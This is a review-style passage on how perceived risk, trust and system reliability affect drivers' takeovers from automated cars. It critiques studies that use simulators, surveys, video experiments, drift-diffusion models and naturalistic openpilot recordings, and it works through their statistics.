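Petersen and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two kinds of risk. Drivers in a simulator searched for a letter Q among many Os on a touchscreen while the automation drove, and they had to take over when a stopped vehicle blocked their lane. In half of the drives the collision warnings were always correct, and in the other half 30% were false alarms. In half of each set, fog cut visibility from about 1,000 feet to 500. Everyone drove all four combinations, in varying order. In preliminary results from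 27 people, false alarms lowered trust and fog made little difference.

Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver behavior*, reported the same pattern from 37 drivers. Low reliability reduced trust in the automation, while low visibility had no significant effect. The fog may have been fairly mild, though. If it was like the fog in the earlier report, drivers could still see a stopped vehicle about seven seconds before reaching it, and they heard a spoken warning just before the vehicle came into view. Worse visibility might have affected trust more.

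Heavy traffic, another external risk, did lower trust in the experiment by Correa-Jullian and colleagues, but less than a fault in the car did. After each drive, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the system, how much they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it was, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. The average was 0.76 points lower when the car failed to warn that it was getting too close, and 0.31 points lower in heavy traffic. Traffic made a difference only in drives with a warning, where the average was 4.96 in light traffic and 4.35 in heavy traffic. Without a warning, it was 3.89 in both.

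Other studies suggest that the two kinds of risk interact. In *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019), which asked people about driving scenarios, a riskier situation lowered trust when the car failed but had little or no effect when the car was reliable. *How Can I Trust You* was partly an attempt to replicate *No Risk No Trust* (2019), whose participants reported the most trust when they drove in a low-risk situation and had read that the system was highly reliable. So rain might lower trust mainly by making people take a swerve more seriously. Testing this would require a rainy drive without swerves and a sunny drive with slight ones.

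The payment incentive may also account for some of the extra takeovers, because Ebinger and colleagues offered it only in the high-risk drive. People who believe that half their money depends on how well they drive have a reason to take the wheel whatever they think of the car. The researchers added the incentive because nobody can get hurt in a simulator, and doing so is common and reasonable.

The low-risk drive also always came first, so the order of the drives could have affected the results. The researchers did not vary the order because collaborators were using the same drives for other questions. They argue that any effect of order should have worked against their hypotheses, since people usually trust and rely on automation more as they use it. Trust also rose over the course of the Delft merging study, which supports their argument.

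Their reply addresses familiarity but not contrast. After fifteen minutes without a fault, a driver may expect the car to make none, so a swerve could reduce trust more than it would have on the first drive. Some participants may also have grown tired of sitting still by the second drive and wanted something to do. I would be surprised if the order of the drives explained a fall of nearly two points on a seven-point scale, but it could have inflated both that fall and the rise in takeovers.

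### How much of the effect goes through trust

Even if the whole difference between the drives were due to risk, it would remain unclear whether people took over because they trusted the car less. This is a question about mediation, which means that one thing affects another by way of a third. In the simplest case, with straight-line relationships, the effects add up like this:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of risk on trust × effect of trust on takeovers)

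The Austrian results supply two of these quantities. The total effect is 3.32 − 1.32 = 2.00 extra takeovers per drive, and the effect of risk on trust is 3.77 − 5.72 = −1.95 points. The missing quantity is how many more takeovers a driver makes for each point of trust lost when the risk stays the same. Suppose it is 0.4. The part that goes through trust is then −1.95 × −0.4 = 0.78 takeovers, and the remaining 1.22 are a direct effect of risk. Other assumed values give very different answers:

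| Extra takeovers per point of trust lost (assumed) | Through trust | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 1.22 |
| 1.03 | 2.00 | 0 |

Every row fits the published averages equally well. Ebinger and colleagues see the joint change in trust and takeovers as support for the feedback loop in which trust guides reliance. But the change is just as consistent with drivers grabbing the wheel because the car is swerving, which they would have done however much they trusted it.

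The researchers could estimate the missing quantity by checking whether the drivers whose trust fell most between the drives also had the largest increase in takeovers. This estimate would probably be too high, because alarm at a swerve could lower trust and prompt takeovers separately. Ratings of perceived risk would help to correct for this, but the article reports none. Participants rated their trust 10 and 90 seconds after each swerve, so any takeover during the swerve came before both ratings and may have affected them.

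Some evidence suggests that the driving situation affects behaviour directly. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues found that drivers who trusted the automation more monitored it less, but that this relationship was weaker in poor visibility. Visibility did not significantly change trust itself, so the fog seems to have affected how much trusting drivers relaxed their monitoring. The result shows that drivers with the same trust can behave differently in different driving conditions, although it concerns monitoring rather than taking over.

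Questionnaire studies suggest the opposite. In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (2021), an online survey of people who used such cars, perceived safety was related to use of the automation only through trust. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* (2023) likewise found that trust influenced actual use, while perceived benefits and a tendency to do other things at the wheel did not. But these surveys measured use in general. How safe a car feels overall could well affect how often people switch on the automation by changing how much they trust it, even if a swerve makes them brake without first changing their trust.

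### A survey about takeovers that nobody had made

Feng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*, tested mediation by trust more directly. In late 2018 they surveyed 277 drivers waiting at car maintenance shops in Hefei. None had driven or ridden in a Level 3 car, so the researchers first showed them a 28-second video of automated driving. The drivers then rated how willing they would be to take over in situations such as heavy rain, roadworks and being in a bad mood. They also answered questions about their trust in the technology, their own driving ability and their perception of risk.

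Drivers who thought a crash more likely trusted automated vehicles slightly less. The standardised coefficient was −0.138, meaning that an increase of one standard deviation in the perceived likelihood of a crash was associated with a decrease of 0.138 standard deviations in trust. Drivers with lower trust had a greater intention to take over, with standardised coefficients of −0.217 for bad weather and −0.113 for difficult roads. Feng and colleagues conclude that trust links the perceived likelihood of a crash to takeover intention.

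This link is weak. For bad weather, the product of the two coefficients is −0.138 × −0.217 = 0.03, so a driver one standard deviation above average in perceived crash likelihood would be only 0.03 standard deviations above average in takeover intention. For difficult roads, the product is 0.016. Drivers who found the automation easier to use were less inclined to take over, and this link was stronger, with direct coefficients of about −0.25 in both cases.

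The researchers also left out any direct path from crash likelihood to takeover intention, so their model could not detect a direct effect. The simple correlations between crash likelihood and intention were slightly negative, at −0.07 for bad weather and −0.08 for difficult roads, and so do not suggest a positive effect, direct or indirect. Two other aspects of risk perception, worry and concern about accidents, were not significantly related to trust, and the researchers dropped both from the model.

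The Chinese drivers who were more confident in their own driving trusted automation slightly more and were no more inclined to take over than less confident drivers. This fits poorly with the older idea that people take manual control when their self-confidence exceeds their trust.

Even a larger survey with stronger correlations would not establish the causal order if it measured everything once, at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that perceived risk and trust have a correlation of −0.5, and trust and the intention to take over have a correlation of −0.4. If perceived risk lowers trust and low trust raises the intention to take over, perceived risk and intention should have a correlation of −0.5 × −0.4 = 0.2. The correlation would also be 0.2 if people who like to be in control come to distrust automation and therefore see it as dangerous, or if trust comes first and separately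 affects both perceived risk and the intention to take over.

Another difficulty is that trust may well affect what people say they would do more than what the same people do when a car drifts towards the lane marking. Someone in a waiting room who says they would take over in heavy rain has time to think about their opinion of automated cars, and may have little else to base that answer on.

### Videos, emotions and confidence

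An experiment can at least establish which event came first. Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception and System Performance*, showed 70 people two recorded rides in real automated cars. The car drove smoothly in one ride, but in the other it failed to get through a construction zone, partly blocked the road and received wrong guidance from its remote support team. Before watching, a third of the participants saw material about the dangers of automated vehicles, a third saw material about their safety benefits, and the rest saw neither.

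This material changed how much people trusted automated vehicles before the rides, but made no significant difference afterwards. Errors had a very large effect on trust, which averaged between 5.1 and 5.4 out of 7 in the three groups after the smooth ride, and between 3.2 and 3.5 after the faulty one.

Avetisyan and colleagues conclude that risk perception matters less than how the car performs, but by "risk perception" they mean which introductory material people saw. Participants' ratings of each ride's risk rose with the errors, from about 3.8 to 5.2, as their trust fell. The experiment therefore shows that general warnings about automated cars have little influence once people have watched one drive. It gives no reason to think that feeling at risk during a ride is unimportant.

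The researchers also examined whether emotions explained the effect of errors on trust. After each ride, participants rated 19 emotions, which the researchers grouped into confidence, hostility, anxiety and loneliness. Trust was 1.85 points higher after the smooth ride. According to the mediation analysis, confidence accounted for 0.87 points of this difference, leaving 0.98 that it did not explain. Anxiety accounted for 0.31 points and hostility for 0.21, but each emotion was analysed separately, so the figures overlap and cannot be added together.

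Confidence may look like the most important emotion partly because it is so close to trust. Its ratings included the words "confident" and "secure", and feeling secure in a car is nearly the same as trusting it. Anxiety is more distinct from trust, and its smaller share suggests that most of the trust people lose when a car makes mistakes does not depend on their becoming anxious. Participants rated their emotions and their trust at the same point after the ride, so lower trust may also have caused some of the anxiety. Because they were watching recordings, the experiment could not show whether anxious viewers would have been quicker to take over.

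## A simulator experiment on how drivers decide to intervene, and why they hesitate

Counting takeovers shows how often drivers intervene, but not how they decide to or why some take longer than others. In *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) timed 64 drivers and tried to explain their response times with a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe decisions people make while information is still coming in. The model is useful for thinking about hesitation, meaning a delay in deciding whether to intervene, because it separates several possible causes. The experiment provides less convincing evidence about which of those causes applied to these drivers.

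### Eight roadworks and a warning tone

Half of the participants were novices who had held a licence for less than a year. The other half had held one for at least three years and had driven more than 5,000 km in the past year. Before driving, they all read a description of the automation that attributed it to one of two made-up brands. Half of each group read that the system had needed two human interventions in 1,000 km of testing and ranked second in an independent evaluation. The other half read that it had needed nine and ranked 14th. The simulated car then drove the same way for everyone.

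Each participant made eight drives, one for each combination of speed (40 or 100 km/h), time of day (day or night) and streetlight spacing (10 or 30 metres). Closer streetlights increase optical flow, the movement of the scene across the driver's view. Each drive reached roadworks after about three minutes of automated driving.

In every drive, a warning tone sounded 150 metres before the roadworks, and the car would hit the barrier if the driver did nothing. Drivers were therefore responding to takeover requests rather than initiating takeovers themselves, and every takeover was necessary. The experiment can show what makes people respond faster to a prompt, but it provides much weaker evidence about unprompted takeovers, in which the driver first has to work out whether anything is wrong.

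Speed also changed how long drivers had to respond. At 40 km/h the car took 13.5 seconds to cover the 150 metres, but at 100 km/h it took 5.4. Drivers who responded faster at the higher speed may have felt they were in more danger, or they may just have noticed they had less time.

Sheng and colleagues also measured perceived risk with a 27-item questionnaire. Some items were about anxiety or the chance of a system error, but others were about whether the system wasted the user's time or made others think the user was foolish. The questionnaire covered much more than how dangerous a situation feels at one moment, which may be why the scores changed so little from drive to drive. Differences between people accounted for 73% of the variance in scores.

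| Comparison | Difference in perceived risk (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced rather than novice driver | −0.57 | −0.99 to −0.15 |
| 100 km/h rather than 40 km/h | +0.07 | −0.01 to +0.16 |
| Closer streetlights | −0.06 | −0.14 to +0.03 |
| Day rather than night | −0.04 | −0.12 to +0.04 |
| Description of a reliable system | −0.08 | −0.50 to +0.34 |

Only driving experience had a significant effect. The description of the system made no detectable difference to perceived risk. Similar descriptions have changed trust in other experiments, so the two groups may well have trusted the car differently, but the researchers did not measure trust.

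### How a decision builds up

Suppose a driver sees the car ahead slow down and wonders whether the automation will brake. The driver gets a little more information each moment, some of it misleading. The drift-diffusion model represents the decision as a running total of this evidence. Signs of danger raise the total towards an upper boundary, where the driver takes over, and reassuring signs lower it towards a lower boundary, where the driver decides to leave the automation on.

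change in evidence = drift rate × time step + random noise

response time = time to reach a boundary + non-decision time

The drift rate, v, is how fast evidence builds up on average. The distance between the boundaries, a, is how much evidence the driver needs before deciding. Non-decision time covers the rest of the response time, mainly perceiving the scene at the start and moving the hands or feet at the end.

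If the total starts halfway between fixed boundaries and the noise has a standard size of 1, the average time to decide is:

mean decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With a = 2 and v = 1, the average is 1 × tanh(1), or 0.76 seconds. If the evidence is twice as strong, so that v = 2, the average falls to 0.5 × tanh(2), or 0.48 seconds. Doubling the drift rate does not halve the time because noise can also carry the total to a boundary. With no drift, the driver would be guessing and would decide after one second on average.

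The chance of reaching the wrong boundary is 1 / (1 + e^(av)). In the example, this is 12% when v = 1 and 2% when v = 2, so stronger evidence makes the driver more accurate as well as faster.

### Weak evidence, a high boundary and slow readiness

A driver may hesitate because the evidence is weak, as when fog hides the car ahead. They may also have a high boundary, perhaps because they dislike interfering with the automation until they are sure. Or they may be slow to perceive and move, perhaps because they were looking at a phone with their hands in their lap. The table shows what the formulas predict for four invented drivers in a situation that requires a takeover.

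| Driver | v | a | Non-decision time | Average response time | Missed takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 0.3 s | 1.06 s | 12% |
| Weak evidence | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 s | 1.22 s | 27% |
| High boundary | 1 | 3 | 0.3 s | 1.66 s | 5% |
| Slow readiness | 1 | 2 | 0.6 s | 1.36 s | 12% |

All three changes make the driver slower to respond, but they affect errors differently. The driver with weak evidence misses more takeovers, while the one with the high boundary misses fewer if there is time to wait. The driver with slow readiness makes the same decisions as the baseline driver, but later. A clearer view of the hazard would help the driver with weak evidence, but would do little for someone whose hands are not near the wheel.

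Errors are therefore very useful for telling the causes of hesitation apart. Sheng and colleagues required a takeover in every drive and analysed only response times, so they had to separate the causes using the shape of the response-time distribution. This is possible in principle but depends heavily on the model being right. It relies on slow readiness delaying even the fastest responses, while weak evidence mostly lengthens the slow ones.

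### What the fitted model attributes to each factor

In the version that Sheng and colleagues fitted, the boundary falls as time passes, because drivers presumably settle for less evidence as a hazard gets closer:

drift rate = 0.116 + effects of speed, optical flow and lighting

starting boundary = 2.873 + 0.197 × experience

boundary after t seconds = 0.370 + (starting boundary − 0.370) × e^(−0.291t)

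non-decision time = 0.253 + 0.342 × reliability

A starting boundary of 2.87 falls to about 1.42 after three seconds. In the fitted model, evidence built up faster at the higher speed and with more optical flow, and slightly more slowly in daylight. Experienced drivers' boundary was about 7% higher than novices', so they responded later. The 95% interval for that difference ran from 0.018 to 0.374, so the difference could be very small.

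Drivers who had read that the system was unreliable had a non-decision time 0.34 seconds shorter than the others (interval 0.10 to 0.54). A car at 100 km/h travels about 9 metres in 0.34 seconds, which could matter when there is a barrier ahead. Sheng and colleagues suggest that these drivers monitored the car more closely and were more ready to act. They report no gaze data, but the explanation is plausible because the Austrian drivers also looked at the road more when their trust was low. If this explanation is right, doubting the automation helps when a takeover is necessary, just as high trust can contribute to a missed takeover.

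The non-decision times are less believable than the difference between them. In the analysis of perceived risk, the researchers coded high reliability as +0.5 and low reliability as −0.5, so the equation gives 0.42 seconds for the high-reliability group and 0.08 seconds for the low-reliability group. The low-reliability group's 0.08 seconds is too short for anyone to hear a tone and turn a steering wheel. Coding the groups as 1 and 0 instead gives 0.60 and 0.25 seconds, which is more realistic.

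### Did the experiment find separate pathways?

Sheng and colleagues conclude that the situation, the driver's experience and the system's reliability affect takeovers through distinct cognitive pathways. But they assigned each factor to a parameter before fitting the model. Speed, optical flow and lighting could change only the drift rate, experience only the boundary, and reliability only the non-decision time. If drivers who doubted the car had needed less evidence before acting, this could only have appeared in the model as a shorter non-decision time.

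The researchers had theoretical reasons for these choices, and they acknowledge that their simulations interpret the chosen structure without testing it further. They did compare it with a model in which every factor affects the drift rate, whose predictions were off by 0.216 seconds on average, compared with 0.076 for the preferred model. This counts against putting everything into the drift rate, but the comparison covers only two of the 27 ways to assign three groups of factors to three parameters.

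Driving experience is the clearest case where another assignment would make sense. Experienced drivers perceived less risk than novices, and this was the only significant effect in the risk analysis. If the evidence that accumulates is about risk, it should build up more slowly for experienced drivers, which would also make them respond later. The results could therefore mean that experienced drivers are more cautious about intervening or that they see less danger.

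The article is also inconsistent about optical flow. Its equation for the drift rate uses the effects from the risk analysis as inputs. In that analysis, closer streetlights slightly lowered perceived risk. Since the researchers fitted a positive coefficient, closer streetlights should slow the accumulation of evidence, but the article reports that they sped it up.

The reported accuracy is also a problem. A drift-diffusion model with no factors, which predicts the same response time for every drive, had an average error of 0.251 seconds. Three standard machine-learning methods used all five factors and had errors of about 0.71 seconds. It is hard to see how they could do almost three times worse than a constant prediction on the same response times. The full drift-diffusion model's error of 0.076 seconds is also surprisingly small, because the model can make only one prediction for each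 of the 32 combinations of factors, and response times in the same situation normally vary by more than that. The researchers say they calculated all these errors for individual drives, but the figures look as though they came from different calculations. They also tested the machine-learning methods on data held out from training, but describe no such test for the drift-diffusion models.

### Letting reliability affect every parameter

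A second experiment gives a better indication of the effect of reliability because it was not restricted to one parameter. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust*, showed 30 people videos of an automated car approaching a broken-down vehicle. The five scenarios ranged from going straight ahead in sunshine to turning left in fog across oncoming traffic, with pedestrians in the road. After each video, participants had six seconds to press a button for "trust" or "distrust", and then saw whether the car succeeded.

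Each person made 240 decisions, in three blocks where the car succeeded 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. They did not know these rates and had to learn them from the outcomes. Ding and colleagues fitted a separate model to each combination of scenario and reliability, letting the drift rate, boundary, starting point and non-decision time vary. The averages over the five scenarios were as follows.

| Car's reliability | Drift rate towards trust | Distance between boundaries | Non-decision time |
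|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12 | 2.12 | 0.10 s |
| 70% | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.09 s |
| 90% | 1.42 | 3.10 | 0.07 s |

Reliability mainly changed the drift rate, though the boundary was also higher for the most reliable car. Non-decision time was only slightly longer when reliability was low, the reverse of what Sheng and colleagues reported. This does not refute their result, because readiness can't vary much when people have finished watching a video and only need to press a button. But these results do show that one factor can affect several parts of a decision, which their model rules out.

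The experiment also clearly shows weak evidence causing hesitation. Participants took longest to decide when the car succeeded half the time and its record gave them little reason to trust or distrust it. Their decisions were not especially good either. They gained 10 points for trusting a car that succeeded, lost 10 for trusting one that failed, gained 5 for distrusting one that failed, and got nothing for distrusting one that succeeded. Trusting the car therefore earned more on average than distrusting it only if its chance of success was above 60%. In the 50% block, the fitted parameters imply that people still trusted the car between 39% and 51% of the time in the three hardest scenarios, although they knew that harder scenarios made failure more likely.

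### Models in which trust changes during the drive

Sheng and colleagues treat the system's perceived reliability as fixed for the whole session. But trust fell and recovered within minutes in the Austrian experiment, so a model of takeovers may need to update trust continuously. The idea goes back to Lee and Moray. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* describes how they modelled changes in trust over 60 trials, spread over three days, in a simulated pasteurisation plant, whereas a model for drivers has to work on a scale of seconds.

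Hu and Wang (2021) developed such a model for adaptive cruise control, in which trust depends on how the system's performance compares with what the driver expects. Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Trust-Aware Control of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Interactions with Human Drivers*, drew on it to describe a person driving behind an automated car:

trust at the next step = trust now + 0.1 × u

u = P if P is at least 0.8; otherwise u = −(1 − P)

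P is the automated car's performance, from 0 to 1, and is higher when the car's planned acceleration is closer to what the person behind expects. Trust rises by 0.09 when P is 0.9 and falls by 0.05 when P is 0.5. Near the threshold of 0.80, a small difference in P can determine whether trust rises or falls. Trust rises by 0.08 when P is 0.80 but falls by 0.021 when P is 0.79.

With these numbers, one good step more than makes up for one fairly bad one. This fits poorly with the evidence in Lee and See's review that an automated system's worst behaviour matters most. Ozkan and Ma chose the threshold and the growth rate from earlier work and tested their controller only in simulations, without collecting trust ratings. They therefore report no predictive accuracy for their version, which also does not include takeovers.

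There is some evidence that adding trust to a model improves predictions of takeovers. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) compared two models of whether people would take over in three types of incident. The first based the probability of a takeover only on the incident, while the second also included the person's current trust. The second model fitted much better, with a log-likelihood of −359 compared with −447 (values closer to zero are better), and it predicted fewer takeovers at higher trust.

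Because the comparison accounts for the type of incident, it is stronger evidence than a simple correlation that trust affects whether drivers take over. Perceived risk could still have a direct effect, because one person can find the same incident more alarming than another does.

### Predicting unprompted takeovers

In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) modelled trust and perceived risk separately, along with mental workload. Their 16 participants drove through a simulated city with Level 3 automation, passing several construction zones where the car had to move into the left lane. Once the automation became available, participants could switch it on and off as they liked, so any takeover was their own choice. The automation could complete the whole route without errors, so no takeover was necessary, but participants did not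 know this. At some red lights and stop signs, the researchers paused the simulation and asked participants to rate their trust, the risk of an accident and their workload.

The model is called hybrid because it combines ratings that change gradually with a switch that is either on or off:

trust next second = a_T × trust now + b_T × construction + c_T

automation on if trust > θ_T, or perceived risk < θ_R, or workload > θ_W

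"Construction" is 1 inside a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form. The constants a, b and c in each equation and the three thresholds θ differ from person to person, so each driver has 12 parameters.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's trust is 0.8 on a clear road and moves towards 0.5 in a construction zone, closing 2% of the remaining gap each second. Perceived risk starts at 0.2 and moves towards 0.7, closing 10% of the gap each second. The driver's thresholds are 0.65 for trust and 0.4 for risk, and workload stays low. Perceived risk passes its threshold after about 5 seconds, but trust takes about 35 seconds to fall below its threshold. The model predicts a takeover only then, because high trust, low perceived risk or high workload is enough on its own to keep the automation on.

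Under this rule, perceived risk cannot prompt a takeover while trust is above its threshold. A driver who trusts the car but brakes in sudden alarm doesn't fit the model, unless their trust threshold is so high that their trust never reaches it. The equations also leave out any effect of perceived risk on trust, and any effect of taking over on either one. Jeevanandam and Jain made these simplifying assumptions to limit the number of constants, and plan to relax some of the assumptions.

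In the fitted models, a threshold on trust alone determined when six of the 16 participants switched the automation on or off. The threshold was on perceived risk alone for three participants, on both trust and perceived risk for two, and on trust and workload for one. The models for the other four used no threshold. These differences suggest that people may take over for different reasons, but the same construction zones lowered trust and raised perceived risk in most participants, so a threshold on either one could predict a takeover at nearly the same time. The typical driver's perceived risk changed fastest and trust slowest, which is consistent with the idea that trust has some inertia.

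For 13 of the 16 participants, the model correctly predicted whether the automation was on or off more than 80% of the time. These figures can overstate how well it predicted drivers' decisions to switch. It reached 90% accuracy for one participant and 100% for two others without predicting a single switch, which is possible if a driver leaves the automation in one state for most or all of the drive.

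In a harder test, Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to the first half of a drive and used it to predict the second half. They did this for the seven participants whose drives the model had described well. Accuracy was above 80% for four of them, but only 67%, 41% and 36% for the other three. For one participant, the model needed only about five minutes of driving and seven sets of ratings to predict all three takeovers in the second half. Another participant's workload had not changed in the first half, so the model could not predict its later changes.

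Jeevanandam and Jain tried to deal with this uncertainty in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026), which reports results from 20 people who did the same drive. This version keeps a range of possible values for the driver's trust instead of a single estimate. The range moves according to the equations and widens each second to allow for unknown influences. It narrows whenever the driver gives a rating or the system observes whether the automation is on. If the observations contradict the range, the system refits the model with the newer data.

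The researchers left out five participants, three because they never switched the automation on or off during the first part of the drive and two because they crashed. For 11 of the rest, the estimated range was compatible with at least 75% of later ratings, though some ranges were wide enough to make this easy. Four participants' ratings were always compatible, but the average range covered 0.4% of the possible values for one of them and 38% for another.

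Jeevanandam and Jain then used the ranges to predict whether the automation would be on 15 to 60 seconds later. They scored the predictions by how often the model gave a higher probability to a moment when the automation was on than to one when it was off, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Seconds ahead | Set-based estimate | Conventional probabilistic estimate | Equations without updating |
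|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 45 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The set-based estimate had the best average score at every interval, but it led the conventional one by at most 0.06, while the standard deviation between participants was at least 0.20. Oddly, predictions also improved the further ahead they were made. Jeevanandam and Jain attribute this to the accumulated observations of when the automation was on, but part of the reason may be that longer intervals excluded more of the early moments from scoring. The median score also rose, from 0.73 at 15 seconds to 0.82 at 60, for the equations without updating, which make the same prediction whatever the interval.

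A car could not easily use either model as it stands, because both need drivers to keep rating their own trust and perceived risk. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest replacing some of these ratings with eye tracking and heart rate. In the Delft road study, however, heart rate rose only when drivers braked hard, which is too late to predict a takeover.

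## Takeovers recorded on public roads: what precedes them and what follows

In a simulator, researchers can stage a danger and ask people about it a few seconds later. They can't stage dangers on public roads, but they can record many more takeovers there, and the consequences are real. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, compiled 16,446 recordings from 364 drivers. They measured how fast each car was closing in on the vehicle ahead before the automation switched off, and how the gap changed afterwards. They did not ask drivers about risk or trust, so the recordings provide only an indirect test of the link from risk to takeover, through quantities such as looming, which was associated with higher perceived risk in the Delft merging study.

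### Setting aside turns, lane changes and red lights

The cars carried software based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people can add to many ordinary cars. In about a third of the clips openpilot was driving, and in the rest it only recorded data while the manufacturer's system drove. The researchers collected some of the recordings around Tampa, Florida, and openpilot users shared others. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the automation switched off to ten seconds after, and combines video of the road with data on speed, pedals, steering and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

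Wang and Zhou call every switch from on to off a takeover, even if the system switched itself off. They sorted the clips by what the car was doing at the time:

| Situation | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lane or merging | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |
| Keeping in lane or following another vehicle | 6,329 | 38% |

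Software first flagged likely turns, lane changes and stops from signals such as steering, indicators and speed, and reviewers then watched the clips. From the stops, the reviewers kept takeovers in which the car slowed down behind another vehicle, unless it was approaching a red light or a stop sign. After a final check, 6,206 of these takeovers remained.

Without this sorting, the data would be of little use for studying danger. Three in five takeovers came with a turn, a lane change or a stop for traffic controls, and the pedal data look the same whether a driver brakes in alarm or for a red light that the car cannot recognise. Treating all 16,446 takeovers as signs of distrust would therefore count many routine manoeuvres, such as left turns.

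The sorting probably also leaves out some of the most frightened drivers, because a driver who swerves into the next lane when the vehicle ahead brakes hard is classed as changing lane. The categories are not always clear-cut. When reviewers relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals 79.4% of the time.

Most of the retained takeovers involved braking or steering. In 65.6% of these, the driver began to brake or steer before the automation switched off, typically by 0.08 seconds, which is consistent with the driver's action usually causing the disengagement. In the other cases, the driver may have pressed a cancel button first or the system may have switched off by itself, and the timing alone is not enough to tell which.

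### Closing in faster than a driver would

Wang and Zhou wanted to know whether drivers take over when the car approaches another vehicle in a way that a human driver would not. For this they needed a model of how people brake. They fitted one to 822 takeovers in which the driver went on following the same vehicle for at least five seconds:

braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^(−0.22) × looming

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, s is the gap in metres, and braking is in m/s². The model also includes a delay of about a third of a second. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a 20-metre gap closing at 5 m/s, looming is 0.25 per second and the model gives hard braking of about 4.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, with the same gap and closing speed, it gives about 2.3 m/s².

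The model assumes that braking doubles when looming doubles, a relationship not derived from the data. It still describes real braking fairly well. When Wang and Zhou tested it on drivers whose data they had not used to fit it, its typical error in the gap over five seconds was 1.34 metres. The error rose to 1.84 metres when the model also had to predict what the vehicle ahead would do.

The researchers then applied the model to the seconds before a takeover, when the automation was still driving. Starting from the car's actual position and speed one second earlier, they calculated how a human driver would have approached the vehicle ahead:

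excess looming = actual looming − looming predicted for a human driver

Looming is the closing speed divided by the gap. Excess looming is the car's actual looming minus the looming that the model's driver would have produced, or zero if the difference is negative. Suppose a car is 53 metres behind a slower one and closing at a steady 3 m/s. A second later the gap is 50 metres and looming is 3/50, or 0.060 per second. If the model's driver would have braked gently and reduced the closing speed to 2.5 m/s, the gap would be about 50.25 metres and looming about 0.050 per second. Excess looming is then 0.010 per second.

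Wang and Zhou related excess looming to takeovers using 1,887 episodes in which the car began to close in on another vehicle. The automation switched off within three seconds in 308 of them. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second (95% interval 10% to 31%). This estimate adjusts for the car's speed, the closing speed, looming itself and its rate of change.

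The automation switched off in about 1.8% of the quarter-seconds in the sample, and 20% higher odds would raise this to about 2.2%. These rates don't apply to ordinary driving, because the researchers deliberately included many episodes that ended in a takeover. An excess of 0.01 is also fairly large for these data, where the median was 0.0036.

Adding excess looming to the model only slightly improved its predictions of when drivers would take over. Wang and Zhou measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), as Jeevanandam and Jain did. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The model scored 0.756 without excess looming and 0.765 with it. This means it would correctly rank about nine more out of a thousand random pairs of moments, where one moment in each pair ended in a disengagement and the other did not.

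The small gain shows only that a comparison with a human driver adds little to closing speed and looming, which the model that scored 0.756 already included. Drivers may still care a good deal about how the car approaches other vehicles. A flexible machine-learning model that used the car's recent motion did about as well without the comparison. Even the best of these predictions would make a mediocre alarm. When the researchers set the full model to flag about 5% of the episodes in which the automation stayed on, it caught 48% of the disengagements, but only 29% at least a second in advance.

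The result fits the idea that rising danger prompts people to take over, and the idea that evidence builds up until they act. It fits equally well with the possibility that a Level 2 driver who notices the car is slow to brake corrects it as a matter of routine, without feeling much at risk.

Wang and Zhou also fitted their model of a human driver to people who had just taken over, some of them because of a hazard. These people may have braked harder than they would on an ordinary approach. If so, the comparison would show excess looming where most drivers would see nothing wrong. Episodes that led to a takeover also began at a lower median speed than the others (17.2 m/s versus 22.5 m/s), and the researchers used different rules to select the two groups. Allowing for speed in the analysis may not remove all the effects of these differences.

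### The seconds after a takeover

In 2,031 of the retained takeovers, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five. The share was almost the same, 78.4%, in the 994 cases where the sensors tracked one vehicle throughout, so a change in which vehicle was tracked does not explain the result.

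It would be easy to conclude that drivers made things worse by taking over. But time to collision often keeps falling for a while even when the driver is braking well enough, as the formula that Wang and Zhou give for its rate of change makes clear:

change in time to collision per second = −1 + (gap × relative deceleration) / (closing speed)²

Relative deceleration is how much harder the driver's car is slowing than the vehicle ahead. In the merge from the start of this report, a 20-metre gap is closing at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. Time to collision starts to rise only when relative deceleration exceeds 5²/20 = 1.25 m/s².

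| Relative deceleration | Change in time to collision per second |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 s |
| 0.625 m/s² | −0.5 s |
| 1 m/s² | −0.2 s |
| 1.25 m/s² | 0 |
| 2.5 m/s² | +1.0 s |

If the merging car is braking at 2 m/s², the driver has to brake at more than 3.25 m/s² for time to collision to rise.

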